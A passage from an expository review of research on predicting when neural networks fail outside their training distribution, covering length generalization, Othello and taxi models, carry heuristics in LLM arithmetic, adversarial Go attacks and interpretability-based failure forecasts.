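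This is close to the comparison an evaluator needs. Both groups learned to add and passed an ordinary test on longer numbers, but one failed on a class of sums that we can describe in advance. However, Zhou and colleagues did not establish how either group added. They present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the networks contain the corresponding programs.

### How far the theory reaches

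*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns the conjecture into a mathematical theory based on a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For example, "more a's than b's" is written as #a > #b. The paper proves that, under an idealized training procedure, a transformer will generalize to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve, once its training inputs are long enough.

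The researchers tested the theory on 17 simple languages, each defined by a rule for which strings belong to it. The models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, and the final test used strings of 101 to 150. The models generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found programs and failed on the other four, for which they had proved that no program exists.

The theory also excludes copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. To see why, suppose Alice reads the first half of an input and Bob reads the second. For the class of algorithms the theory covers, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs in about C log N bits, where N is the length of her half and C is fixed for a given algorithm. But a random string of N letters, each a or b, contains N bits. N grows much faster than log₂ N, which is only about 10 when N = 1,000, so for any C, a long enough string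 contains more information than Alice can send.

No C-RASP program can decide whether an arbitrary string has an even number of a's. But if a string can have at most fifty a's, a program can accept counts of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will eventually generalize on this limited task, but in experiments they did not. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute this to the length of the program, which needs 26 cases, whereas a program for "more than fifty a's" needs only one comparison. They proved that the number of training examples required grows at most exponentially with program length for the kinds of C-RASP program they studied. This is an upper limit, so the task could require an enormous number of examples, but the proof does not show that it does.

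The program with 26 cases is correct on every input it is meant to handle, but it works like a memorized table, so a forecast can't depend only on whether some correct program exists. The theory can predict that a model will generalize eventually, but for C-RASP in general there is no way to compute how long the training inputs must be.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) connects these predictions to the networks' internals by recovering short programs from small transformers that generalize to longer inputs. The same method fails on transformers that don't generalize. This is the most direct evidence here that the two groups work differently. But failing to extract a program doesn't show that a network uses a patchwork of heuristics, because the network might contain an algorithm that the method can't express.

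Most of these experiments train a small transformer from scratch on one task. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the theory to retrieval and copying tasks to study the effect of pretraining on large amounts of text. The guarantees again depend partly on whether the item the model must find is unique.

### Detours in Othello

Othello players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own, and the trapped tiles then change colour. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* finds that the network computes the board's contents using many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, although it may also have learned a more compact algorithm.

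*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes such rules by a tile, a direction and the number of tiles to flip. Rules of this form can cover the whole game, because only 960 patterns make a move legal, counting every square where a player can move, every direction and every run of tiles that fits on the board. A network that tracked the tiles accurately and had a correct rule for each pattern would never misjudge whether a move is legal. One comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that rules like these may be close to the best solution for a network of this design, since a general rule would also need a separate copy for each place on the board.

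Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that the models learn the layout of the board. This is compatible with the models relying on many local rules, which could together produce an accurate board.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. To force the networks into unusual games, they replaced each move, with a set probability, with the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They ran the same test on networks that predicted the turns of taxis in Manhattan. The table shows how often the whole game or route was valid.

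| Training data | No detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship Othello games | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Artificial Othello games | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Shortest taxi routes | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random taxi routes | 99% | 100% | 93% |

The heuristic analysis of OthelloGPT studied a network trained to predict legal moves. That network resembles the one trained on artificial games, though the two studies may have used different copies. If the result for the artificial-games network also holds for the one analyzed, a patchwork of heuristics can handle detours almost perfectly. A simple explanation for the difference is the training data, since championship players avoid the odd positions that detours create.

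### A good map and a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues attributed the taxi networks' failures to incoherent internal maps. Part of their evidence came from a compression test, which takes two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. Even the network trained on random routes failed in half of the cases. By the reasoning above, this suggests that the network relies on heuristics, because how the taxi reached the corner should not affect which continuations it accepts.

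In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside that network and found an accurate street map. They could identify the taxi's current corner from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of corners. In 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, including the 94 pairs that failed it, both routes led to the same, correct internal position. The network represented the shared corner correctly and made its errors later in the ride.

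They trace these errors to interference. The network stores more than 4,500 corners in a small set of overlapping signals, so the signal for a wrong corner can be the strongest when the signal for the right one is weak. This happens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of a test with more distant destinations. Many mix-ups are harmless because the network gives similar signals to corners where the same turns are legal.

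When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal, the success rate in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This confirms that weak signals cause some of the failures, but about three-quarters of the failures remained. A smaller network trained on random routes had a map of similar quality but succeeded on 77.5% of detours without a strengthened signal. Map quality is therefore a poor predictor of which of these networks will handle detours better.

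The networks trained on shortest routes seem to lack a comparable map. In the one that learned from simulated traffic, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17.1% of corners, and the network succeeded on only 0.2% of detours. It had the same design and size as the larger random-route network, and both almost always predicted legal turns on familiar routes. Even this conclusion depends on the measure, since Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the correct corner in 92% of examples from the same kind of network.

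This is the most closely matched comparison here of two networks with apparently different mechanisms, but it has the same weakness as the Othello comparison. Random routes wander and double back, so they resemble detours much more than shortest routes do. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the better map and how much from practice on similar routes, and the training data probably produced both.

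### The planetary orbit test

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network carries over to a related task. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them.

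The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to find a formula that fitted the predictions, and it returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had pieced together separate heuristics for different tasks.

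The experiment shows that predicting orbits extremely well did not prepare the network to predict forces, but it is weaker evidence about how the network predicts orbits. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them with forces, so a network could have a general method for predicting orbits without representing gravity. The five strange formulas may also exaggerate the differences between samples, because a formula search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise.

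### Rings on a Go board

The Go program KataGo is a much stronger system that fails on a narrow class of inputs. Go players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

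The adversary's most effective method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The method also worked against other strong programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Repairs have only partly worked. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested extra training on positions with such rings, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring attack. A forecaster who knew about the first attack could therefore have predicted the general form of the later failures without knowing the exact moves.

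These failures look like what a patchwork of heuristics would produce, though an algorithm with a faulty step could fail in the same way. A player has to follow a ring all the way round to judge whether it is safe, and rules about local patterns may not do this. The attackers designed their attacks from KataGo's behaviour and did not establish how its network judges a group. Because they searched for weaknesses, their win rates don't measure how often KataGo would make such mistakes in ordinary games.

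### Are heuristics enough?

A common view on AI safety forums is that a capable system needs only recombined heuristics. Each layer of a network applies many simple rules, and later layers apply more rules to the results. With enough rules, a network could approximate any behaviour, including what we would call reasoning.

Critics reply that if there is no limit on how many rules a network has or how they combine, any network fits the description and we can't predict anything from it. One suggested remedy is to limit how many other rules each rule may depend on. Supporters accept the criticism of the strongest version, but they expect that researchers will be able to understand the individual rules, and that claim is easier to test. Understanding the rules may still not be enough to understand the network, since even a computer built from simple logic gates is complicated.

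Both sides have cited an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 decoded words whose letters had all been shifted along the alphabet. It was unusually accurate when the shift was 13 places, the most common version in online text, which suggests memorized rules. It also did better on short shifts than on long ones, as expected of a model that moves through the alphabet step by step and sometimes makes an error. A supporter of the heuristic view answered that a rule for moving one letter along, applied a limited number of times, would produce the same decline.

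Column addition shows why both descriptions can fit. We can write it as a table of 200 narrow rules, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, such as "7 and 5 with no carry gives 2, carry 1". A model that reuses this table for every column can add numbers of any length. A model with a separate copy of the table for each of three columns would have 600 rules and get every three-digit sum right, but it would have no rule for a fourth column.

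The heuristic view is therefore still consistent with the Othello case, where the board has a fixed size and a finite set of rules can cover it. It also fits the models that add starting from the units digit, if they apply the same rules at every digit. It is less helpful for predicting failures, because it doesn't distinguish the model with 200 rules from the one with 600.

### The difference that remains

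None of the comparisons above meets every condition for a direct test.

| Comparison | Same training data? | Equal on familiar inputs? | Mechanisms known? | Tested after a shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication with and without spaces | Same task, different format | No | Only with spaces | No |
| Addition from the units or the leading digit | Same task, different order | Nearly | No | Yes |
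| Othello networks | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Taxi networks | No | Nearly | Partly, and disputed | Yes |

Li and colleagues' bracket models learned from the same data and scored alike before they diverged on unfamiliar strings, but the two candidate solutions were both short rules.

We can predict a network's failures better by knowing whether it reuses its rules than by classifying those rules as heuristics or an algorithm. A network that doesn't reuse them should start to fail on combinations its training data didn't cover, such as a fourth column of digits or a longer chain of carries. Reuse can keep a network accurate well beyond that point, but accuracy still depends on how precisely it carries out each step and how many steps it has room for. The taxi networks, for instance, have no trained signals for positions beyond the 99th move, so they could not navigate a longer ride even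 with a perfect map.

An evaluator can test whether a model reuses one rule by varying where the rule applies and keeping the rest of the problem the same. If the model handles a carry correctly in each of the first ten columns but fails in the eleventh, it probably has separate rules for those columns or has lost track of its position. If errors become gradually more common as the carry passes through more columns, a chance of error at each column is a better explanation, and the evaluator can use the error rate on short chains to predict the rate on longer ones.

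## Calculating where a known heuristic will fail

An evaluator who knows which rule a model follows can calculate where it will fail before running it. Baeumel and colleagues did this for addition in *The Lookahead Limitation*, the source of the one-column rule, under which a model guesses between 402 and 302 for 147 + 255. Their forecast is exact enough to check against both the models' answers and the arithmetic behind the forecast.

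### The rule and its formulas

A model that writes its answer from left to right needs each carry before it writes the digits that produce it. To write the 4 in 402, it has to predict a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens.

If *t* is the sum of the digits in a column and *c* is the carry coming into it, then

next carry = ⌊(t + c) ÷ 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Since *c* comes from the same formula one column further right, the exact carry can depend on every column to the right.

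Baeumel and colleagues suspected that models use only one of those columns. They had trained probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B at the point where each model was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer. The probes identified the answer's tens digit much better than its units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time at every layer (guessing gives 10%).

Under this hypothesis, the model knows *t* for the next column but not the carry into that column. When it adds *k* numbers, the unknown carry lies between 0 and c_max = ⌊9k ÷ 10⌋, which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. The model is then left with two candidates for the carry it needs:

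⌊t ÷ 10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max) ÷ 10⌋.

If they agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, the rule picks one at random.

| Sum | Tens column | Candidate carries | First digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 4 + 9 = 13 | ⌊13 ÷ 10⌋ = 1 and ⌊14 ÷ 10⌋ = 1 | 4, always right |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 4 + 5 = 9 | ⌊9 ÷ 10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10 ÷ 10⌋ = 1 | 3 or 4 |
| 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901 | 8 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 28 | ⌊28 ÷ 10⌋ = 2 and ⌊31 ÷ 10⌋ = 3 | 8 or 9 |

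With two numbers, only a column sum of 9 is ambiguous. With four numbers, every column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous, because the incoming carry can be as large as 3.

### The forecast and the results

Two digits have 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18. The rule gives the correct first digit for 18 of them and has a 50% chance on the other, which is ambiguous, so Baeumel and colleagues forecast a first-digit accuracy of (18 + 0.5) ÷ 19 = 97.4%. Four digits have 37 possible sums, nine of them ambiguous, so the forecast is (28 + 4.5) ÷ 37 = 87.8%.

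They then gave the models 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. Gemma got the first digit right 97.12% of the time, and 98.04% when the prompt included one solved example. Mistral's figures were 94.60% and 97.46%.

To locate the errors, the researchers also built five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. The last two columns give the share of correct first digits.

| Pattern | Example | Is the rule certain? | Mistral | Gemma |
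|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| A carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| The tens produce a carry themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| The tens add to 9 and the units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | No | 77% | 81% |
| The tens add to 9 and nothing carries | 256 + 142 = 398 | No | 71% | 86% |

The rule predicts very well which classes of sums will go wrong. Nearly all the errors fell in the two classes it marks as uncertain.

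Llama-3-8B got at least 99% in all five sets because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so it doesn't have to produce the first digit before the others. To make it produce some digits before others, Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens of three digits. It did well when the hundreds column produced a carry by itself, as in 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where the hundreds digits add to 9 and a carry arrives from the tens. They found the same pattern in Llama-3-70B in a later version of the paper. The six-digit test had no set of sums where the hundreds digits add to 9 and nothing carries from the tens, so it can't show whether the model guesses in these cases or always leaves out the carry.

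### Weighting the column sums

The 97.4% forecast is based on the incorrect assumption that all 19 column sums are equally common. Only one pair of digits adds to 0, while ten pairs add to 9, so one in ten columns adds to 9, nearly twice the assumed 1 in 19.

The correction that follows is our own calculation and not the paper's. If the digits are random, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the rule is uncertain for the c_max highest of these. The ambiguous share is therefore c_max ÷ 10, and the rule gets half of those cases right:

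forecast accuracy = 1 − c_max ÷ 20.

This gives the earlier figure of 95% for two numbers, and 85% for four. The measured figures in the table are for prompts without a solved example.

| Numbers added | Forecast with equal weights | Forecast with random digits | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 90% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 83.4% | 79.2% |
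| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 15.8% | 43.6% |

For two numbers, the corrected forecast still agrees with Mistral's 94.60%, but the other three results are now two to three points above it. With 5,000 sums, we would expect chance to account for only about half a point. Smarter guessing wouldn't close the gap either, because a model that saw only the next column and always chose the likelier carry would reach about 96%, which is below both of Gemma's results.

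The two sets in which the tens add to 9 make the same point more directly, because the only relevant difference between them is in the units column. A model that ignored that column and wrote the carry on some share *q* of these sums would get *q* right when there is a carry and 1 − *q* right when there isn't, so it would average 50% over the two sets whatever *q* is. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma 83.5%, so both must have been using some information about the units.

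The original forecast came close because its two mistakes nearly cancelled. It was based on 5.3% of sums being ambiguous and models getting half of those wrong, which gives an error rate of 2.6%. About 10% are actually ambiguous, and Mistral got 26% of those wrong, which also gives 2.6%. An evaluator who saw only the overall score would have had no reason to doubt the forecast.

The problem is easier to see in the later version, whose abstract calls the heuristic an "upper bound" on performance. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% of first digits right without a solved example and 99.2% with one. On the two ambiguous sets, it got the whole answer right in 94% of the sums with a carry and 80% of those without. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this model tends to write the carry when unsure. That would explain why accuracy is higher on the sums with a carry, but not why the two figures average 87%.

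On longer sums, by contrast, both models did worse than either forecast, slightly with four numbers and far worse with eight. A solved example in the prompt brought the models closer to the forecast, but Baeumel and colleagues report that the models still fell short on sums of eight to eleven numbers, perhaps because such sums are rare in training text. The first digit is also only part of the answer. Without a solved example, Gemma got about 38% of four-number sums completely right and Mistral about 42%.

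The assumption that the model guesses by coin flip also matters more on these sums. With four random numbers, a tens column ending in 7 overflows only if the units add to at least 30, which happens 2% of the time. One ending in 9 overflows if the units add to at least 10, which happens 93% of the time. A model that looked ahead only one column but guessed the more likely carry would get about 95% of first digits right, compared with 85% for one that flipped a coin. So even if we know how far ahead a model looks, our forecast of its accuracy can be off by about ten points unless we also know how it guesses.

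### Carries as a noisy quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a different account, in which every column to the right counts, but distant ones count less. They define the "carry potential" as

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …,

where t₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, t₂ that of the column after it, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the exact carry. For the first digit of 147 + 255, Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1.

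In this account, the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

Pr(wrong carry) = Q(δ ÷ σ) + Q((1 − δ) ÷ σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the true carry, and the second covers estimates that reach the next whole number. With σ = 0.05, the first term for 147 + 255 is Q(0.4), or about 34%, and the second is practically zero.

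Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The error rate rose steeply when Φ was near a whole number and fell almost to zero halfway between whole numbers. A curve with σ = 0.05 explained about 80% of the variation. In the column they examined most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one. The noise, σ, grew to 0.12 with four addends and 0.25 with five. The error curve had the same shape in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

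They also shifted the model's activity along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one. A digit with a potential of 1.96, which the model had wrongly rounded up, switched to the right value after a shift of about 0.1. One with a potential of 2.36 needed a shift of about 0.5. We would expect this if the model's choice depends on whether a graded quantity crosses a threshold.

The one-column rule keeps the first term of Φ and replaces the rest with a coin flip. Both accounts therefore predict most errors in the same place, and many of Baeumel and colleagues' results fit both. In the six-digit test, for example, the sum that caused trouble has a potential of 1.016. In the later version of their paper, they also copied the activity of Gemma-2-9B's tens neurons from 347 + 482, where the tens carry, into 347 + 231, where they don't. This raised the probability of a first digit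 of 6 instead of 5 by 48.8 percentage points. The result confirms that the tens column supplies a carry signal but doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the units. Either rule could also result from many small contributions by separate neurons.

To tell the accounts apart, an evaluator needs sums for which their predictions differ. We calculated the error rates below ourselves, using σ = 0.05 for the noisy account.

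| Sum | Tens column | Φ | Errors under the one-column rule | Errors under the noisy account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 259 = 408 | 9 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 151 + 251 = 402 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% |

The second and fourth sums have the same answer and the same potential, so they have the same chance of error under the noisy account. Under the one-column rule, the model should get the second sum wrong about half the time and the fourth sum right. Testing a given model on a few hundred sums of each kind would be enough to tell which account fits it.

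The existing data favour the noisy account on one point. With σ = 0.05 and random digits within each set, it predicts 68% accuracy when the tens add to 9 with a carry and 76% without one. The average of 72% is close to Mistral's 74% and well above the 50% that any strict one-column rule allows. This is only suggestive, because σ comes from a different model adding three longer numbers. The noisy account also predicts two or three errors per hundred when the tens themselves produce a carry. Mistral made none and Gemma made one, but sets of 100 are too small for that difference to mean much.

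### What the forecast depended on

Both forecasts work because carries cause most errors on short sums. They become less accurate when the model also makes other kinds of errors. If the model had a 50% chance of error on one column in ten, it would get about 38% of twenty-digit sums right (0.95¹⁹), but *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral-7B got only 2% right. Intervening in the model as it ran raised its accuracy to 38%, so at least some of those failures were not due to a fixed limit on what it could do.

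*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's accuracy on long sums by counting the columns whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. If the model gets the carry from each such column wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This fitted the pattern of first errors in Gemma 3 27B well, but the reasoning models tested also made many errors by shifting one number relative to the other, which no rule about carries would predict. The count can't distinguish the one-column rule from the noisy account, because it includes the tens columns of both 147 + 255 and 151 + 251.

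A rule that works for one operation may not work for another. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested the noisy account on products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, and it fitted the errors worse than a flat line. But when the model got a tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. Similar-sized Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern, so an evaluator would have to identify the dominant error again for each model and operation.

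An accurate forecast also requires the right distribution of inputs. Suppose someone uses a model to check that pairs of amounts add up to 500, such as 147 + 353. Unless both amounts end in zero, their units digits add to 10 and their tens digits add to 9. About nine in ten of these sums are therefore ambiguous, and the one-column forecast falls from 95% to 55%. On the noisy account, they all have a potential of exactly 1, so this user would see about half the first digits wrong, even though the model looks nearly perfect on random sums.

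Checkable answers also help, because an evaluator can trace a wrong digit to a particular carry. But the rule doesn't fully determine the wrong answer. If a model misses the carry in 246 + 155 = 401 and gets the other digits right, it should write 301. Baeumel and colleagues found that models tended to write 391 instead, which is closer to the true total. For 256 + 142 = 398, models that wrongly started with 4 tended to write 400 rather than 498.

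Baeumel and colleagues mainly studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any steps. A model that first writes down the carries no longer has to predict them, so neither formula would apply to it without changes.

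## Predicting failure from a model's internal activity

The carry formulas work because researchers had already found a rule that describes how models add. For most skills, nobody knows such a rule, but an evaluator with access to the model can still record its internal activity on familiar problems and look for signs of how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

### Forecasting a rule from attention

The bracket models described earlier suit this kind of forecast because their scores on familiar strings did not predict how they would judge strings such as "))((". Li and colleagues compared the judgements of all 270 models on such strings and found one cluster near the counting rule, one near the nesting rule, and a third that followed neither. The 18 models in the third cluster accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise.

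This first-symbol heuristic would get only about 75% of the familiar strings right, because it accepts every balanced string and half of the unbalanced ones. The 18 models got at least 99% right, so they must have relied on something else for familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many other single-layer models seemed to use the heuristic only temporarily during training. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that tends to remove components a network no longer needs. An evaluator who correctly identified how these models handled familiar strings would still have wrongly predicted how they handled unfamiliar ones.

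The clusters also don't match the rules exactly. Models with three layers varied widely, and only three of the 270 models rejected every unfamiliar string, as the nesting rule requires.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads at the end of each familiar string, where the model produces its answer. In the string "()))", for example, the running count of opening brackets minus closing ones is 1, 0, −1 and −2. The nesting rule forbids a negative balance, so the last two brackets are violations. Both rules reject this string, since it has more closing brackets than opening ones, so the model's answer doesn't reveal its rule. But a head that gives high attention to exactly the last two brackets, or to exactly the first two, separates violations from other brackets, which counting alone doesn't require. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical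 if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Lacking such a head was less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected more than half of the strings had none.

Li and colleagues then tested the forecast on models they had held back. The table gives the AUC-ROC for predicting whether a model belongs to the nesting cluster. In the right-hand column, the held-back models also had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the predictor's training data.

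| Information used | Held-back models | Held-back models with a new training setup |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If there are other models trained in the same way, their behaviour predicts the new model's failures better than its internal activity does. Internal activity is more useful when the training setup is new, as it usually is for someone evaluating a newly released model. However, the forecasts became noticeably less accurate in that case.

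### Predicting a rule without finding its cause

The ablations complicated the apparent role of hierarchical heads in applying the nesting rule. Most of the heads were what Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, which attend to violations if the string's last bracket is a violation and to the other brackets if it isn't. A rarer type, called violation-detecting, always attends to violations.

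Li and colleagues disabled these patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often on unfamiliar strings, as we would expect if the heads helped to apply it. But models with sign-matching heads did so more often. The sign-matching pattern thus suppressed the nesting rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would follow the rule. Li and colleagues suspect that the pattern is either a side effect of learning the rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

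Some heads also change their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. All of these strings end with a balance of zero, so a sign-matching head should attend to the brackets that are not violations. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations instead. For the ablation results above, Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablation tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both types.

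Ablation on familiar strings would have revealed little of this. It lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at only 0.24. The models may have backup components that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that interpretability researchers need further evidence or assumptions to extend an ablation result from the prompts they tested to new ones.

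Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions. In the familiar examples, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a model can form the same question by following a rule to move the first auxiliary to the front or a rule to move the main one. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

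Here the predictor was a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did so too, so the head is a useful but far from decisive predictor. Its AUC-ROC on held-out models was 0.76. Disabling the heads changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point, so again the pattern predicted behaviour even though the models did not seem to depend on it.

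Each of these forecasts covers a whole class of inputs. They also require knowing in advance which rules a model might have learned, and both experiments used tasks designed to allow exactly two such rules.

### Checking a mechanism on a new question

Predicting whether a single answer will be correct needs a different approach. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Jing Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start with a mechanism already found in a model and check whether the model still uses it on a new question. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (Jing Huang is not the Huang of the length-generalization theory.)

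One of their tasks asks whether a price lies within a range, for example whether $5 is between $3 and $8. The proposed mechanism checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. The model should answer yes only if both are true. To find where the model stores the result of each check, the researchers look for a part of its internal activity that has the predicted effect on the answer when they swap it between two questions.

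Suppose the new question uses pounds instead of dollars. The model says that £5 is between £3 and £8. If it used the proposed mechanism, the lower-bound check must have come out as true. Counterfactual simulation tests this as follows:

1. Take a familiar question that the model got right, such as whether $4 is between $6 and $9. The answer is no, because $4 fails the lower-bound check, although it passes the upper-bound check.
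2. Run the model on this question, but replace the activity that stores the lower-bound check with the corresponding activity from the pounds question.
3. See whether the answer changes to yes, as it should if the copied activity means "true".
4. Repeat this with other familiar questions, and test the upper-bound check in the same way.

The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer. If 18 out of 20 do, the model probably used its usual mechanism, so the method predicts that its answer about pounds is right. If only 6 do, the model probably reached its answer another way, so the method predicts an error.

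Value probing is cheaper. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar questions to read the value of a check from the activity that stores it. For a new question, the score is the probability that the classifier gives to the likeliest value:

score = max(Pr(true), Pr(false)).

The method predicts a right answer at a score of 0.97, because the activity clearly resembles one of the two values, and a wrong answer at 0.55, because the activity is close to the boundary between them.

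Both methods can miss errors that come from a clear but wrong internal representation. If the model clearly represents £5 as being below £3, the classifier will be confident, and the swaps may match the model's wrong answer perfectly. Counterfactual simulation also requires the model's answer to the new question, so it detects likely errors only after the model has answered and is not a failure forecast in the sense used here. Value probing can sometimes work from the question alone.

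### Results on ten changes

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks, with two changes to each. They compared the methods with confidence scores, which use the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, and with an ordinary probe trained on the model's activity at the end of the question to separate right from wrong answers. The table gives the AUC-ROC for one change to each task.

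| Task | Change | Best confidence score | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | New currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Which of two names is not repeated? | Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? | Unrepresentative examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An extra option that says A is correct | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
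| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On the price task, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 with the usual dollar signs but only 0.63 with the new currency sign, so a test on familiar questions is not enough. Many parts of the model's activity can distinguish right from wrong answers on familiar questions, but few still do after a change.

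The advantage was smallest where researchers knew least about the mechanism. The multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and have little in common except that the model must choose a lettered option. On familiar questions of this kind, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, slightly below the best confidence score of 0.81. The method can check whether the model carried its chosen option through to the answer, but not the reasoning needed to choose correctly, such as the algebra in a math question.

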